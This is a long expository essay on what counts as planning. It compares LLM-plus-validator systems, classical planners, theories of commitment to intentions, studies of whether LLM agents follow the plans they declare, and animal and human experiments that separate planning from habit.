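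In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that a language model could not act as its own critic. They had asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points matched, and found it no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own work made the results worse, because it passed over correct colourings and settled on wrong ones. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues used a second call to the same model to review each action before an agent took it. About two thirds of the runs still ended in an impossible action, and the share of runs that exhausted their budget rose from 0.6% to 15%.

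*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) attributes such discouraging results to weak self-evaluation in earlier attempts. In its method, the model writes out the state and checks every action's preconditions, much as a validator does. This improves plans without outside help.

Better self-criticism still does not guarantee valid plans. Suppose half of a model's proposals are valid, and its critic accepts 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the others. Of every 100 proposals, the critic accepts 45 valid plans and 5 invalid ones, so one accepted plan in ten fails. The system is sound only if the critic never accepts an invalid plan.

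### Which part of the loop plans?

Kambhampati and colleagues call the language model in this loop an idea generator and deny that it plans. But the validator doesn't seem to plan either, since it only accepts or rejects what it receives.

Valmeekam and colleagues mention the extreme case of replacing the language model with a generator of random strings. With a validator, it would eventually succeed. The three-block problem has 18 possible actions, counting each choice of blocks separately, so there are 18⁶ = 34,012,224 sequences of six actions, only one of which is valid. A random generator would need about 34 million guesses on average, yet the combined system would be exactly as sound as one built around o1-preview.

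So the guarantee comes from the validator, while the language model lets the loop find a plan in a few rounds. It seems most natural to say that the whole loop plans. Breadth-first search also has one component that proposes actions and another that tests for the goal, and neither would count as a planner on its own. On this reading, a language model that cannot plan by itself becomes part of a sound planner when a validator checks every plan.

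Katz and colleagues recommend using the language model only once, to write a planner that people can test and then run with little computation. The model then has the same role as the person who invented the fixed block procedure. It might write the code that lists the states reachable with one action and the code that recognises a goal, and leave the rest to an ordinary search program. If the code omits an action, the planner may miss plans, and if it allows an impossible action, the planner may return invalid ones. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had language models write a program for a whole domain. These programs are provably sound relative to the formal rules, and they solved more competition problems than classical planners did within the same time and memory.

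### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees depend on the rules being accurate. Kambhampati and colleagues write that a plan returned by LLM-Modulo is "guaranteed correct by its model". If the rules omit the fact that two blocks are glued together, a sound planner can return a plan that doesn't work. This matters more when a language model also writes the rules. Katz and colleagues report that most such systems check the syntax of the rules but rarely look for missing preconditions or unintended side effects. A defender can answer that a conditional guarantee is still useful, because when a plan fails, the user knows to look for the error in the rules.

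The proofs also assume that programmers implemented the algorithm correctly. Anyone can check a plan by replaying it, but a report that no plan exists is harder to check. A planner can support such a report with a certificate. One kind is a set of states that includes the starting state but no goal state, and that no action can leave. For the circular tower, this is the full set of 22 states. For an impossible 8-puzzle board, it is the 181,440 boards with an odd count. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) presents a certificate checker for problems in which actions take time, along with a formal proof that the checker is correct. A user may not learn much from such certificates about why no plan exists. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), explaining this is still a largely open problem, even for classical planners.

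Completeness assumes unlimited time and memory. For standard planning problems, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A program can decide it using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description, and it is at least as hard as any other problem with this property. No known method decides all such problems quickly. Breadth-first search could prove that a twenty-block problem has no plan, but at a billion states per second it would take about ten thousand years to check all 3.3 × 10²⁰ arrangements.

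Every practical planner therefore stops at some limit, and a planner that has run out of time has not shown that no plan exists. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with two classical planners on 48 Blocksworld problems, with a limit of 300 seconds. GPT-5.2 solved all 48, in about 102 seconds each. OPTIC solved 22 and Fast Downward 13. The paper used problems chosen to strain classical planners, so the comparison is weak evidence about typical problems. But a user with five minutes for each of these problems would have got more plans from GPT-5.2, which has no guarantee, than from either classical planner.

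*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) proves that for a richer kind of planning problem, no program can always tell whether a plan exists, even with unlimited resources and only one agent. The proof turns a known undecidable puzzle into a planning problem. Each action adds one string to each of two rows, and the agent can reach the goal only if both rows end up spelling the same thing. A planner could still find any plan that exists by trying longer and longer sequences of actions, but it could not always report that there is none.

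### Planners without proofs

Researchers called programs planners long before they could prove guarantees about them. Cordell Green's logic-based program used a method that was complete in principle, but Fikes and Nilsson gave up completeness when they built STRIPS, which worked on one part of a goal at a time. A standard counterexample is to swap the contents of two memory registers with the help of a third. Copying either register into the other erases a value that the other half of the goal needs, so STRIPS fails whichever half it achieves first. A valid plan has to begin by copying one value into the third register, which achieves neither half.

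The soundness of STRIPS was in doubt too. In 1987 the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz showed how its lists could leave false statements in the model. Suppose the model contains "Bratman is at the hotel" and also "Bratman is at the hotel or the station". An operator that takes him to the airport might delete only the first statement, and the program could then rely on the second, which is now false, in a plan. Lifschitz worked out conditions that prevent this.

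David Chapman, who later wrote Blockhead, published *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* in the same year, 16 years after STRIPS. He found that earlier planners of the kind he studied were complicated and ill-defined. He reduced them to a simple program called TWEAK and proved it correct and complete.

Such proofs later became common, but some successful planners were still incomplete. In 2007, William Cushing, Kambhampati and two colleagues pointed out that this was true of the planners that had won the competition's temporal track in 2002, 2004 and 2006. To save work, these planners only considered starting an action at certain moments, such as when another action ended. Suppose a roast takes 60 minutes, a sauce takes 10, and both must be ready at the same time. The cook has to start the sauce at minute 50, when nothing else begins or ends, so these planners would never consider it. Kambhampati's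 own group had built a planner of this kind, Sapa. Cushing and his colleagues criticised these programs but still called them planners.

### A good planner or a planner at all?

This history supports the reply that guarantees distinguish good planners from poor ones, and that a system can plan without them. Guarantees are also not enough to make a system a planner. The fixed block procedure is sound and complete for solvable Blocksworld problems, and a full answer table is sound and complete for three blocks. To exclude both, a defender would have to demand guarantees for any problem that can be stated formally, and then STRIPS and the temporal competition winners would not count as planners either.

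Defenders can still say that a proof of soundness shows something about how a system works, which a high score does not. Breadth-first search is sound because it checks every action against the rules before adding it to a plan. A weaker criterion would not require a proof, only that a planner check its candidate plans against the rules and that the result affect what it returns, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. STRIPS, Sapa and the whole LLM-Modulo loop meet this criterion, while the answer table and the random generator do not. A reasoning model would meet it on problems where it replays its steps in writing and changes the plan when it finds an error. When o1-preview returned full plans for impossible problems, it had either skipped that check or got it wrong.

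## The view that planning means holding to a plan

Breadth-first search is sound and complete, but on the view that planning means holding to a plan, a program that runs it does only part of what planning requires. The program prints six block moves and halts, and the plan has no further effect on it. If a user then asks for a second plan that conflicts with the first, the program cannot detect the conflict. If someone knocks the tower over, the program does nothing. On this view, a plan must also settle what the planner will do and guide its later thought and action, as Bratman's decision to fly home on Sunday guided his.

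The main argument for the view is that planning would be pointless if planners didn't hold to their plans. Someone who works out a good route to the airport, then works out another, and never settles on either will miss the flight. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, lists a further reason from Bratman's work, the snowball effect. Acting on a plan changes the world in ways that often make it more sensible to continue. For example, someone already halfway to the airport in a cab no longer has the bus as a serious option.

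An obvious objection is that travel agents plan holidays they don't intend to take. A defender can answer that the agent only devises a plan, while the client who adopts it has one. Even the agent is committed to something, such as finishing the booking by Friday.

### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, made the idea of commitment exact by stating when an agent may give up. Their basic notion is a persistent goal. In simplified notation, an agent has a persistent goal that p when

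P-GOAL(p) = GOAL(later p) ∧ BEL(not p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(never p), not GOAL(later p))

The first part means that the agent has chosen that p should come true later, and the second that it believes p isn't true yet. The third means that the agent can't drop the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), describing the theory in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent that gives up only on these two grounds "fanatically committed". In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque also let an agent hold a goal relative to a reason. The agent may then drop the goal if it stops believing the reason.

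Suppose Bratman's goal is to be at the airport by seven, because his flight leaves at eight.

| What happens | Condition met | May he drop the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| His friend drives him to the airport | Achieved | Yes |
| A flood closes every road to the airport | Impossible | Yes |
| The airline cancels the flight | The reason is gone | Yes, unless he is fanatically committed |
| The six o'clock cab doesn't come | None | No, he has to find another way |
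| The hotel starts showing a good film | None | No |

When a traveler's cab to the airport doesn't come, he gives up the goal of taking that cab because it has become impossible. He keeps the goal of reaching the airport, since the cab was only a means to it and he can still get there another way. A committed agent can therefore change its steps without abandoning its plan.

The conditions don't determine how strong a commitment is, because that depends on what goes into the reason, which the formula doesn't specify. If Bratman's reason were "my flight leaves at eight and nothing better has come up", the film would end his commitment to going. If it were only "my flight leaves at eight", he would have to go to the airport even if his friend collapsed at the table.

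In this theory, intending an action means having a persistent goal of doing it while believing that one is about to do it. The belief rules out accidents. If Bratman boards the wrong bus and it happens to stop at the airport, he hasn't carried out his intention to go there. *Cohen and Levesque*, a set of notes on the theory hosted by the University of Oxford, lists seven properties that the two wanted any account of intention to explain. One is that agents track whether their attempts succeed and tend to try again if they fail. Another is that they need not intend every side effect they expect. Bratman expects his cab to add to the traffic, but if it doesn't, he won't try to add to it some other way.

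Breadth-first search loosely meets part of this definition. It continues until it has found a plan or shown that none exists, which resembles the first two conditions for giving up. But it searches only for a plan for the tower, and it stops before anyone has moved a block.

### Plans as something to consult

Cohen and Levesque specify when to give up a goal, but they say much less about how closely to follow the steps of a plan. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, thought AI researchers had greatly exaggerated how closely people follow them. Her report *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), which became an influential book in 1987, opens by contrasting two ways of navigating at sea. European navigators chart a course and relate every move to it. Navigators from Truk, in the Pacific, start with a destination and respond to the wind and waves on the way. In her view, all action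 depends on circumstances in this way, even when people have a plan. A plan is more like a map than a model of an action, and a map can leave out most of the detail because the traveller can also see the terrain.

Agre and Chapman made a similar argument about machines in *What are plans for?* (an MIT memo in 1988, published as a paper in 1990). Most AI systems treated a plan as a program. A smart planner wrote it, and a dumb "executive" carried it out one instruction at a time, returning control to the planner if something went wrong. They thought such plans would have to be impossibly detailed, and that the executive would miss opportunities. For example, an executive sent to fetch a pen from the kitchen would walk past one on a desk outside the door, because no precondition of its plan had failed.

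They proposed that using a plan is more like following spoken directions. To test this, they gave three people who didn't know the area directions from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway: "left out the door, down to the end of the street", then across Essex Street, left up the hill and first right. All three found the station, although the directions didn't mention that Essex Street had no sign near that corner, or that the walkers would have to go around a fence. They worked out these details when they got there.

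Agre and Chapman found the same flexibility in videotapes of people playing arcade games together. When one player called "Turn left!", the other often went on to the next doorway first, or turned right to shoot a monster before turning back. One player passed the turn to pick up an energy pod and then came back. The players did not treat these responses as disobedience.

These observations count against committing to a fixed list of actions, but Bratman never required that, since his plans are partial. He disagrees with Agre and Chapman about how much authority a plan has. They describe a plan as one resource among others, "on an equal basis" with a scratch pad or a string around a finger, for an agent that continually decides afresh what to do. Bratman thinks much of a plan's value is that it saves people from having to keep making the same decisions.

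The subway walkers suggest a way to reconcile the two accounts. They kept deciding how to proceed, such as how to get around the fence, but as far as the report shows, they didn't reconsider whether to go to the station. They were committed to the destination and the main turns. Makowski similarly argues that plans need stability but also plasticity, which means they should adapt to the demands of the planner's environment. An agent can therefore depart from the steps of its plan and still meet the commitment criterion, as long as it departs from them to carry out the plan.

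### Do language models settle on anything?

A language model has to represent what it will do before it can be committed to doing it. In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Iwan Williams of the University of Copenhagen compares two candidates for such a representation with five features that philosophers associate with intentions. Intentions direct behaviour, can concern the distant future, can be abstract, involve commitment, and constrain one another as parts of larger plans.

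One candidate is the function vector. Given the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old" and then the word "up", a model will answer "down". Researchers identified the attention heads that contribute most to such answers and combined their average outputs into a single vector. When they inserted this vector into a model given only the word "common", the model answered "rare". The vector works somewhat like an abstract intention to give the opposite. The other candidate is a feature like the one that represented "rabbit" before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its line about the starving rabbit.

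Both candidates did fairly well on abstraction and on influencing later output, but Williams considers commitment their weakest point (*#26 Iwan Williams*, AITEC Philosophy Podcast). Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and both seemed to influence the line. Desires can conflict like this, but forming an intention is supposed to mean choosing between them. A person may want to spend the same week in Denmark and in Thailand, but can't sensibly intend both. The model's final word also comes from a random draw, so another run could end differently.

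Friedman and Duede (2026) reply in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that people also often choose and carry out plan A in a way that keeps plan B available, so the influence of a second option doesn't rule out commitment to the first. This is a fair point about the features, but it doesn't explain the random draw. A traveller who keeps the bus as a fallback takes it because the cab fails to come, not at random.

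They also object more generally that finding a state inside a network and matching it to a list of features can't show that it is a belief, desire or intention, because other states would match the list equally well. For example, a lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. To tell acceptance from belief, we have to see what the lawyer does when the stakes or the evidence change. Testing a model for commitment would similarly mean changing the situation after it has chosen, for instance by offering it a seat in the limousine once it has settled on the cab.

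Behaviour alone can mislead too. Suchman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random, but the students found a consistent line of advice. When an answer contradicted an earlier one, they decided that the counsellor had learned more or had a deeper purpose. People who judge from a conversation that a chatbot is keeping to a plan could make the same mistake. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, recommend combining controlled behavioural experiments with interventions on a network's internal states. This would help guard against both errors.

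In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models represent the world by the standards of several leading theories. In one of their main examples, a model was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and a probe could read the contents of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. But beliefs, desires and intentions also require stable dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive, and they leave open whether models have such dispositions. Whether models commit to plans is part of that open question, since a model could represent the board perfectly and still change its strategy at every move.

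### How often agents keep to their own plans

When a model writes down its plan, its commitment could also depend on the text, which may guide the model the way a shopping list guides a shopper.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow their own plans. Three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, each wrote a plan for a task and then tried to do the task in a standard loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result. Nothing forced them to follow the plan. A program counted a plan as kept only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of kept plans among the three models.

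| Tasks | Plans kept overall | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 6–21% |
| WebArena (using websites) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 18–52% |

The rates for long plans could be low even if agents are just as likely to follow later steps as earlier ones. An agent that carries out each step in order 80% of the time would complete 33% of five-step plans and 13% of nine-step plans, which is roughly the pattern in Mind2Web.

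The scoring is also stricter than Cohen and Levesque's conditions. Suppose an agent plans to search the drawer and then the table for some keys, but sees them on the table as it comes in. If it skips the drawer, it has broken its declared plan for a good reason, yet it gets the same score as an agent that forgets the drawer. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a way to separate revision from drift, in which a language model judges how well an agent followed its first plan and, separately, any later one. One of the paper's examples of a fault is an agent abandoning its most recent plan. But the judge must count every omitted step as a failure, even if the omission did no harm, so an agent that skips the drawer because it has seen the keys could still lose marks.

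Some evidence suggests that many of the departures were not sensible. When Oota and colleagues replaced the standard loop with software designed for each type of plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. However, the program that did best on ALFWorld tried several plans and kept the best result, so part of the gain there may have come from extra attempts. Another let the agent revise the remaining steps after each result, so the improvement isn't evidence for following plans rigidly.

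Agents pay some attention to plans. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which programming agents worked under eight variations of a plan supplied by someone else. The agents fixed more problems with the standard plan. They did worse with a poor plan than with none, which would be surprising if they had ignored it. Periodic reminders reduced violations and could improve success, suggesting that the agents sometimes departed from a plan they were able to follow.

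If software has to repeat or enforce the plan, the model and the software together may meet the commitment criterion even when the model alone does not. The same is true of Shakey, because STRIPS stopped once it found a plan, but the robot's execution monitor kept using the plan.

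## How experiments separate planning from habit

An observer can check whether an agent carries out its declared steps, but not whether it foresaw their results. Psychologists have long faced a harder version of this problem with animals, which can't declare their steps in advance. A rat that turns left towards food may expect to find food there, or it may turn left only because doing so has worked before. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) points out that planning and model-free learning should produce similar behaviour in most laboratory tasks.

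Psychologists designed experiments in which planning and habit should lead to different choices. After training an animal, they change something, let the animal learn about the change without practising a response to it, and watch what it chooses next.

### Mazes and levers

Edward Tolman's experiments on latent learning tested whether rats could use knowledge of a maze that they had gained without reward. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) simulates a similar test on a grid. An agent first wanders through the maze at random and finds no reward. It then repeatedly starts at one spot and receives a reward there, without walking there from anywhere else. Back at the entrance, an agent that knows how the parts of the maze connect can immediately work out the shortest route to the reward.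 A model-free agent can't, however fast it learns. It stores a value for each place based on the rewards that have followed, and it has to walk from the entrance to the reward before the values near the entrance can change.

Tolman's detour experiments changed the route instead of the reward. The experimenter blocked the shortest path to the food and tested whether the animal switched to the next shortest without further practice.

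Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal will still work for food it no longer wants. In the design that Akam and colleagues describe, an animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and another lever for pellets of a second flavour. The experimenters then pair one flavour with illness, away from the levers. In the test that follows, the levers deliver no pellets, so the animal can't learn anything new from the taste. An animal that foresees the outcome should avoid the lever for the flavour paired with illness. A model-free learner should press both equally, because it learned the value of each lever when both flavours were good. The second lever serves as a control, since illness might make the animal less willing to press anything.

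Trained animals typically pass this test at first, but after much more training they can keep pressing the lever for food they no longer want. Researchers have interpreted this as a shift from planning to habit. If they are right, an animal can plan its lever presses early in training and later press the same lever for the same pellets without planning.

### A reward reached by a rare transition

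In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task for people that repeats a similar test on every trial. Each of the 17 participants completed about 200 trials. A trial began with a choice between two options, A and B. Option A led to one coloured state (say, blue) 70% of the time and to another (red) 30%. For B, the odds were reversed. In either state, the participant chose again and could win money. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

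Suppose someone chooses A, which usually doesn't lead to red, but reaches red this time and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because choosing A ended in a win. A planner concludes that red is now the better state and that B leads there more reliably, so it switches to B.

For example, suppose each colour offers only one option and every estimate starts at 0.5. Each outcome moves an estimate one fifth of the way towards 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. The win raises the planner's estimate for red to 0.6. Option A is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

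| After choosing A | Model-free values of A and B | Next choice | Planner's values of A and B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (common), win | 0.60, 0.50 | A | 0.57, 0.53 | A |
| Red (rare), win | 0.60, 0.50 | A | 0.53, 0.57 | B |
| Blue (common), loss | 0.40, 0.50 | B | 0.43, 0.47 | B |
| Red (rare), loss | 0.40, 0.50 | B | 0.47, 0.43 | A |

The participants showed signs of both strategies. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. A signal in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward, also reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that matched people's choices, though the researchers had expected it to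 follow only the model-free values. Planning and habit may therefore be less separate in the brain than the tests suggest.

### Passing the tests without looking ahead

These tests are good at identifying a learner that stores only how well its actions have worked in the past, but a learner that stores richer information can pass many of them without simulating anything when it chooses an action.

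One possibility is the successor representation. For each place, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other place from there, with later visits counting for less. It stores the reward at each place separately. The value of a place s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) w(s′),

where M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′, discounted for delay, and w(s′) is the reward there. The agent learns M by gradually correcting its predictions as it moves around. When it has to choose, it only multiplies and adds.

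Suppose a short and a long corridor lead to the same room, which is two steps from the first square of the short corridor and four steps from the first square of the long one. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the agent has stored 0.9² = 0.81 for the short corridor and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 for the long one. If it learns that the room contains a reward of 10, the corridors' values immediately become 8.1 and 6.6. The agent takes the short corridor on its first attempt, so it passes the latent-learning test. It can pass devaluation tests for the same reason.

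Now a barrier closes the far end of the short corridor. The agent starts beside the barrier and learns that it can't get through from there. But its stored number for the first square is still 0.81, so it enters the short corridor and walks up to the barrier. Russek and colleagues found that no choice of parameters lets this agent pass the detour test. Some early experiments suggest that animals can manage such detours, so they doubt that this mechanism alone explains animal behaviour. They also propose improved versions that either recompute M before each choice from predictions of single steps or update it by replaying past experience.

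It is debatable whether the basic agent plans. Russek and colleagues call M "a sort of long-run transition model", so the agent has knowledge of where its routes lead. But it retrieves a summary of that knowledge instead of tracing a route step by step.

Akam and colleagues found an even simpler way to pass the two-step task. A learner can treat the last outcome as a cue and acquire four habits. It chooses A after a win at blue or a loss at red, and B after a win at red or a loss at blue. These match the planner's choices in the table, but the learner doesn't need to know where A and B lead. It can learn the habits from reward alone, because the place where it last won helps predict which first choice will pay off next.

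The original task also gives people little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner 55.8%, while random choices won 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* likewise found no advantage for planning. In Akam and colleagues' simplified version, which has more predictable transitions and clearer differences in reward, the planner won 64.9% and the model-free learner 59.4%. But the simplification also made the four habits more rewarding than simple model-free learning, so a heavily trained animal would have reason to acquire them.

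*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a remedy: occasionally swapping the usual destinations of A and B. After a swap, the four habits give the wrong answers, whereas a planner only has to update what it knows about the transitions. Researchers can also mistake planning for habit. Kuperwajs and colleagues mention work arguing that people who seem model-free may be planning with wrong assumptions about the task.

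### Do jays and ravens plan?

Researchers have the same dispute about birds that seem to prepare for the future. In the best-known experiments, Raby and colleagues (2007) tested whether California scrub-jays would store food for the next day's breakfast. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. Over six days, each jay spent some mornings in a compartment that provided breakfast and others in one that didn't. On the sixth evening, the jays could store food in both compartments for the first time, and they stored more in the one without breakfast. In a second experiment, each compartment provided a different food, and the jays preferred to store each food in the compartment that hadn't provided it.

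The jays had only one opportunity to store food, so they couldn't have learned from earlier retrievals which choice worked better. But they may tend to store a food where they have found little of it before. This habit would spread out their stores and protect them from thieves without the jays having to think about the next day.

Amodio and colleagues tested whether Eurasian jays plan or follow a habit, using nine birds in one experiment and eight in another. The birds visited three compartments in rotation over nine days. In the second experiment, food was present only every other day. A jay that started in compartment A on a day without food would find no food there on two of its three visits. If it had a habit of storing food where it had usually found none, it should store food in A. But the rotation would bring it back to A on the tenth day, when food was due again, so a planner should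 store its food elsewhere. The jays spread their food evenly across the compartments. This is weak evidence against planning in general, because a jay had to track two overlapping cycles to pass.

The breakfast result has also been hard to extend to other species. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, Canada jays did not show it. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, suggest that the study's six birds may have been too few.

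Brea and colleagues also built a simulated jay that learns by association and never imagines the future. Its tendency to store food in a place slowly grows when it is hungry there, which is enough to reproduce the breakfast result. Finding stored food strengthens the tendency, and finding it missing or spoiled weakens it. Brea and colleagues compared this model with 28 published experiments, 11 of them on planning. It reproduced about half of the most important statistical results with as many simulated birds as in the real studies, and 85–90% with ten times as many. A model that planned by replaying past events did no better. These figures somewhat overstate the models' success, because the parameters were adjusted separately for each experiment. The comparison still shows that the existing results don't favour planning over association.

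Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) reported that ravens plan for tool use and bartering. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes the experiments. The ravens first learned to put a stone into an apparatus for a reward, and to exchange a bottle cap for one with a person. They also handled other objects that never earned a reward. In the tests, a raven chose between the useful object and three useless ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. It could use the object only after 15 minutes, or after 17 hours in another experiment. Some tests added a small piece of food that the raven could take at once, but the ravens usually chose the stone or cap instead.

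Lind simulated these tests, and similar ones with apes, using 500 simulated animals that learned by association. Each animal stored a value v for every behaviour in response to an object or situation, and a value w for the object or situation itself. After each step, these changed as follows:

Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the natural reward value of whatever comes next, w′ is its learned value, and α is the learning rate, which Lind set at 0.2. Suppose the learned values start at zero and the reward is worth 6. The first success raises the apparatus's learned value to 1.2. The next time the animal takes the stone and reaches the apparatus, some of that value passes back to the stone, raising its learned value to 0.24. After enough repetitions, the stone is worth more than the small piece of food, and the animal chooses it without imagining the exchange to come. When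 Lind removed w from the model, the simulated animals took the food instead.

The simulation matched the main patterns, including the ravens' nearly perfect choices when they could use the object immediately, but it underestimated their success with the stone. It fitted worst in the last ape experiment, where two new apes brought back the right tool in only 2 of 16 trials. Lind concludes only that associative learning can't be ruled out, since a simulation can't show that ravens actually learn this way. But Osvath and Kabadayi had defined flexible planning as deciding about a future that the animal can't currently perceive, in an area of behaviour for which it has no inborn tendency. Lind's simulated animals meet that definition, although they can't imagine any future. Someone who thinks the simulated animals don't plan needs a stricter definition and tests for it. Lind recommends testing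 animals without rewards, as in devaluation experiments, so that they can't learn during the test.

### What a capable agent must contain

A clever enough learner may always be able to imitate a planner on a limited set of tests. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead study agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. They prove that such an agent's choices must contain a world model, meaning an estimate of the probability that a given action leads from one state to another.

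Their proof assumes a world with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state, and doesn't choose at random. It receives goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence, including goals that offer a choice between two or more sequences. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. An observer can then estimate every P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

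√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the 70% transition from A to blue, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 when n is 11 and at most 0.07 when n is 101. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

To recover the model, the observer gives the agent either-or goals and sees which alternative it pursues. For example, the agent might have to choose at the start whether to aim for A leading to blue at most r times in 100 attempts, or more than r times. If the true probability that A leads to blue is 70%, a good agent will switch from the second alternative to the first as r increases, at a value near 70.

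Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal without containing a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to worlds that the agent can't fully observe, and requires less of the agent.

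The theorem makes it hard to argue that a broadly capable agent has learned nothing about the consequences of its actions. But Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem proves only that a model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. In a small world, a lookup table that held the best action for every state, goal and stage of progress would meet the theorem's conditions. An observer could recover the probabilities from the table's answers, even though each answer is only a stored result.

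Evidence that an agent uses a model has to come from what happens while it chooses. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe such evidence in rats. When a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, activity in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, represents places further and further along the possible paths. These sweeps closely match the route the rat then takes, as expected if the rat were looking ahead, but a match alone doesn't show that they cause the choice. Bush and colleagues could test for causation in the Sokoban agent by changing its internal plan and seeing it take a different route.

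## Which criteria would exclude human planners

Almost everyone agrees that people plan. If people fail a criterion for planning, either the criterion is too strict or there must be some reason their failure doesn't count against them, and that reason might also apply to machines. A criterion could exclude everyone, only some people, or people only on certain occasions, such as when they act from habit.

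### How people do on block problems

The most direct evidence comes from a study in which Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, taken from the same collection the researchers used to test GPT-4. Each participant read the rules, practised on a worked example and wrote a plan for one new problem, then translated the plan by picking each action from a list. According to an earlier version of the paper, the researchers also read the written plans, in case someone had planned correctly but picked the wrong action.

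Of the 50 participants, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan. Of those plans, 35 were as short as possible, although the task didn't require this. The other 11 participants each included an action that the hand could not carry out at that point in the plan. In a further study, 10 of 49 people who worked without help failed in the same way. Across both studies, 78 of 99 people produced a valid plan.

Whether the valid-plan criterion excludes these people depends on the pass mark. A mark of 90% would exclude the participants as a group but admit the reasoning model o1-preview, which solved 98% of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems. Each person attempted only one problem, so the results don't show who would fail again. The criterion would exclude about a fifth of people if they can't solve such problems, but it would exclude people only on some occasions if nearly everyone gets about one problem in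 five wrong.

People have much more trouble meeting the demand for guarantees. A sound planner never returns an invalid plan, so a person who includes even one impossible action is not sound. Twenty-one of the 99 people did so on a single problem with at most five blocks, and it is hard to believe that anyone could avoid it for a lifetime. A person could carry out breadth-first search with pencil and paper but might copy a line wrongly, so the proof that the algorithm is sound would not apply to the person. People can more easily meet the weaker version, which only requires planners to check their plans.

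### How far ahead people look

It is harder to establish whether people search. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied people playing four-in-a-row, the game Chen and colleagues later used to test language models. They wrote a program meant to play the way people do. It scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a line, then explores the most promising continuations and drops those that look poor. It also makes mistakes, because its scores contain random noise and it sometimes misses a pattern.

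The researchers adjusted the program's settings until its choices best matched one person's moves. They measured that person's planning depth as the length of the program's preferred line of play, counting both players' moves. This was usually four to six moves. The fitted program predicted 41% of the moves left out of the fitting, far more than random guessing would, and did worse without its tree search. The squares it examined also tended to be the ones people looked at.

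This is good evidence that people search, but how deeply they search is less certain. The estimated depth is greater than participants reported and greater than some earlier estimates. The program often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, and a version that stops sooner gives lower estimates. Van Opheusden and colleagues think people plan the first few moves concretely and the later ones more loosely.

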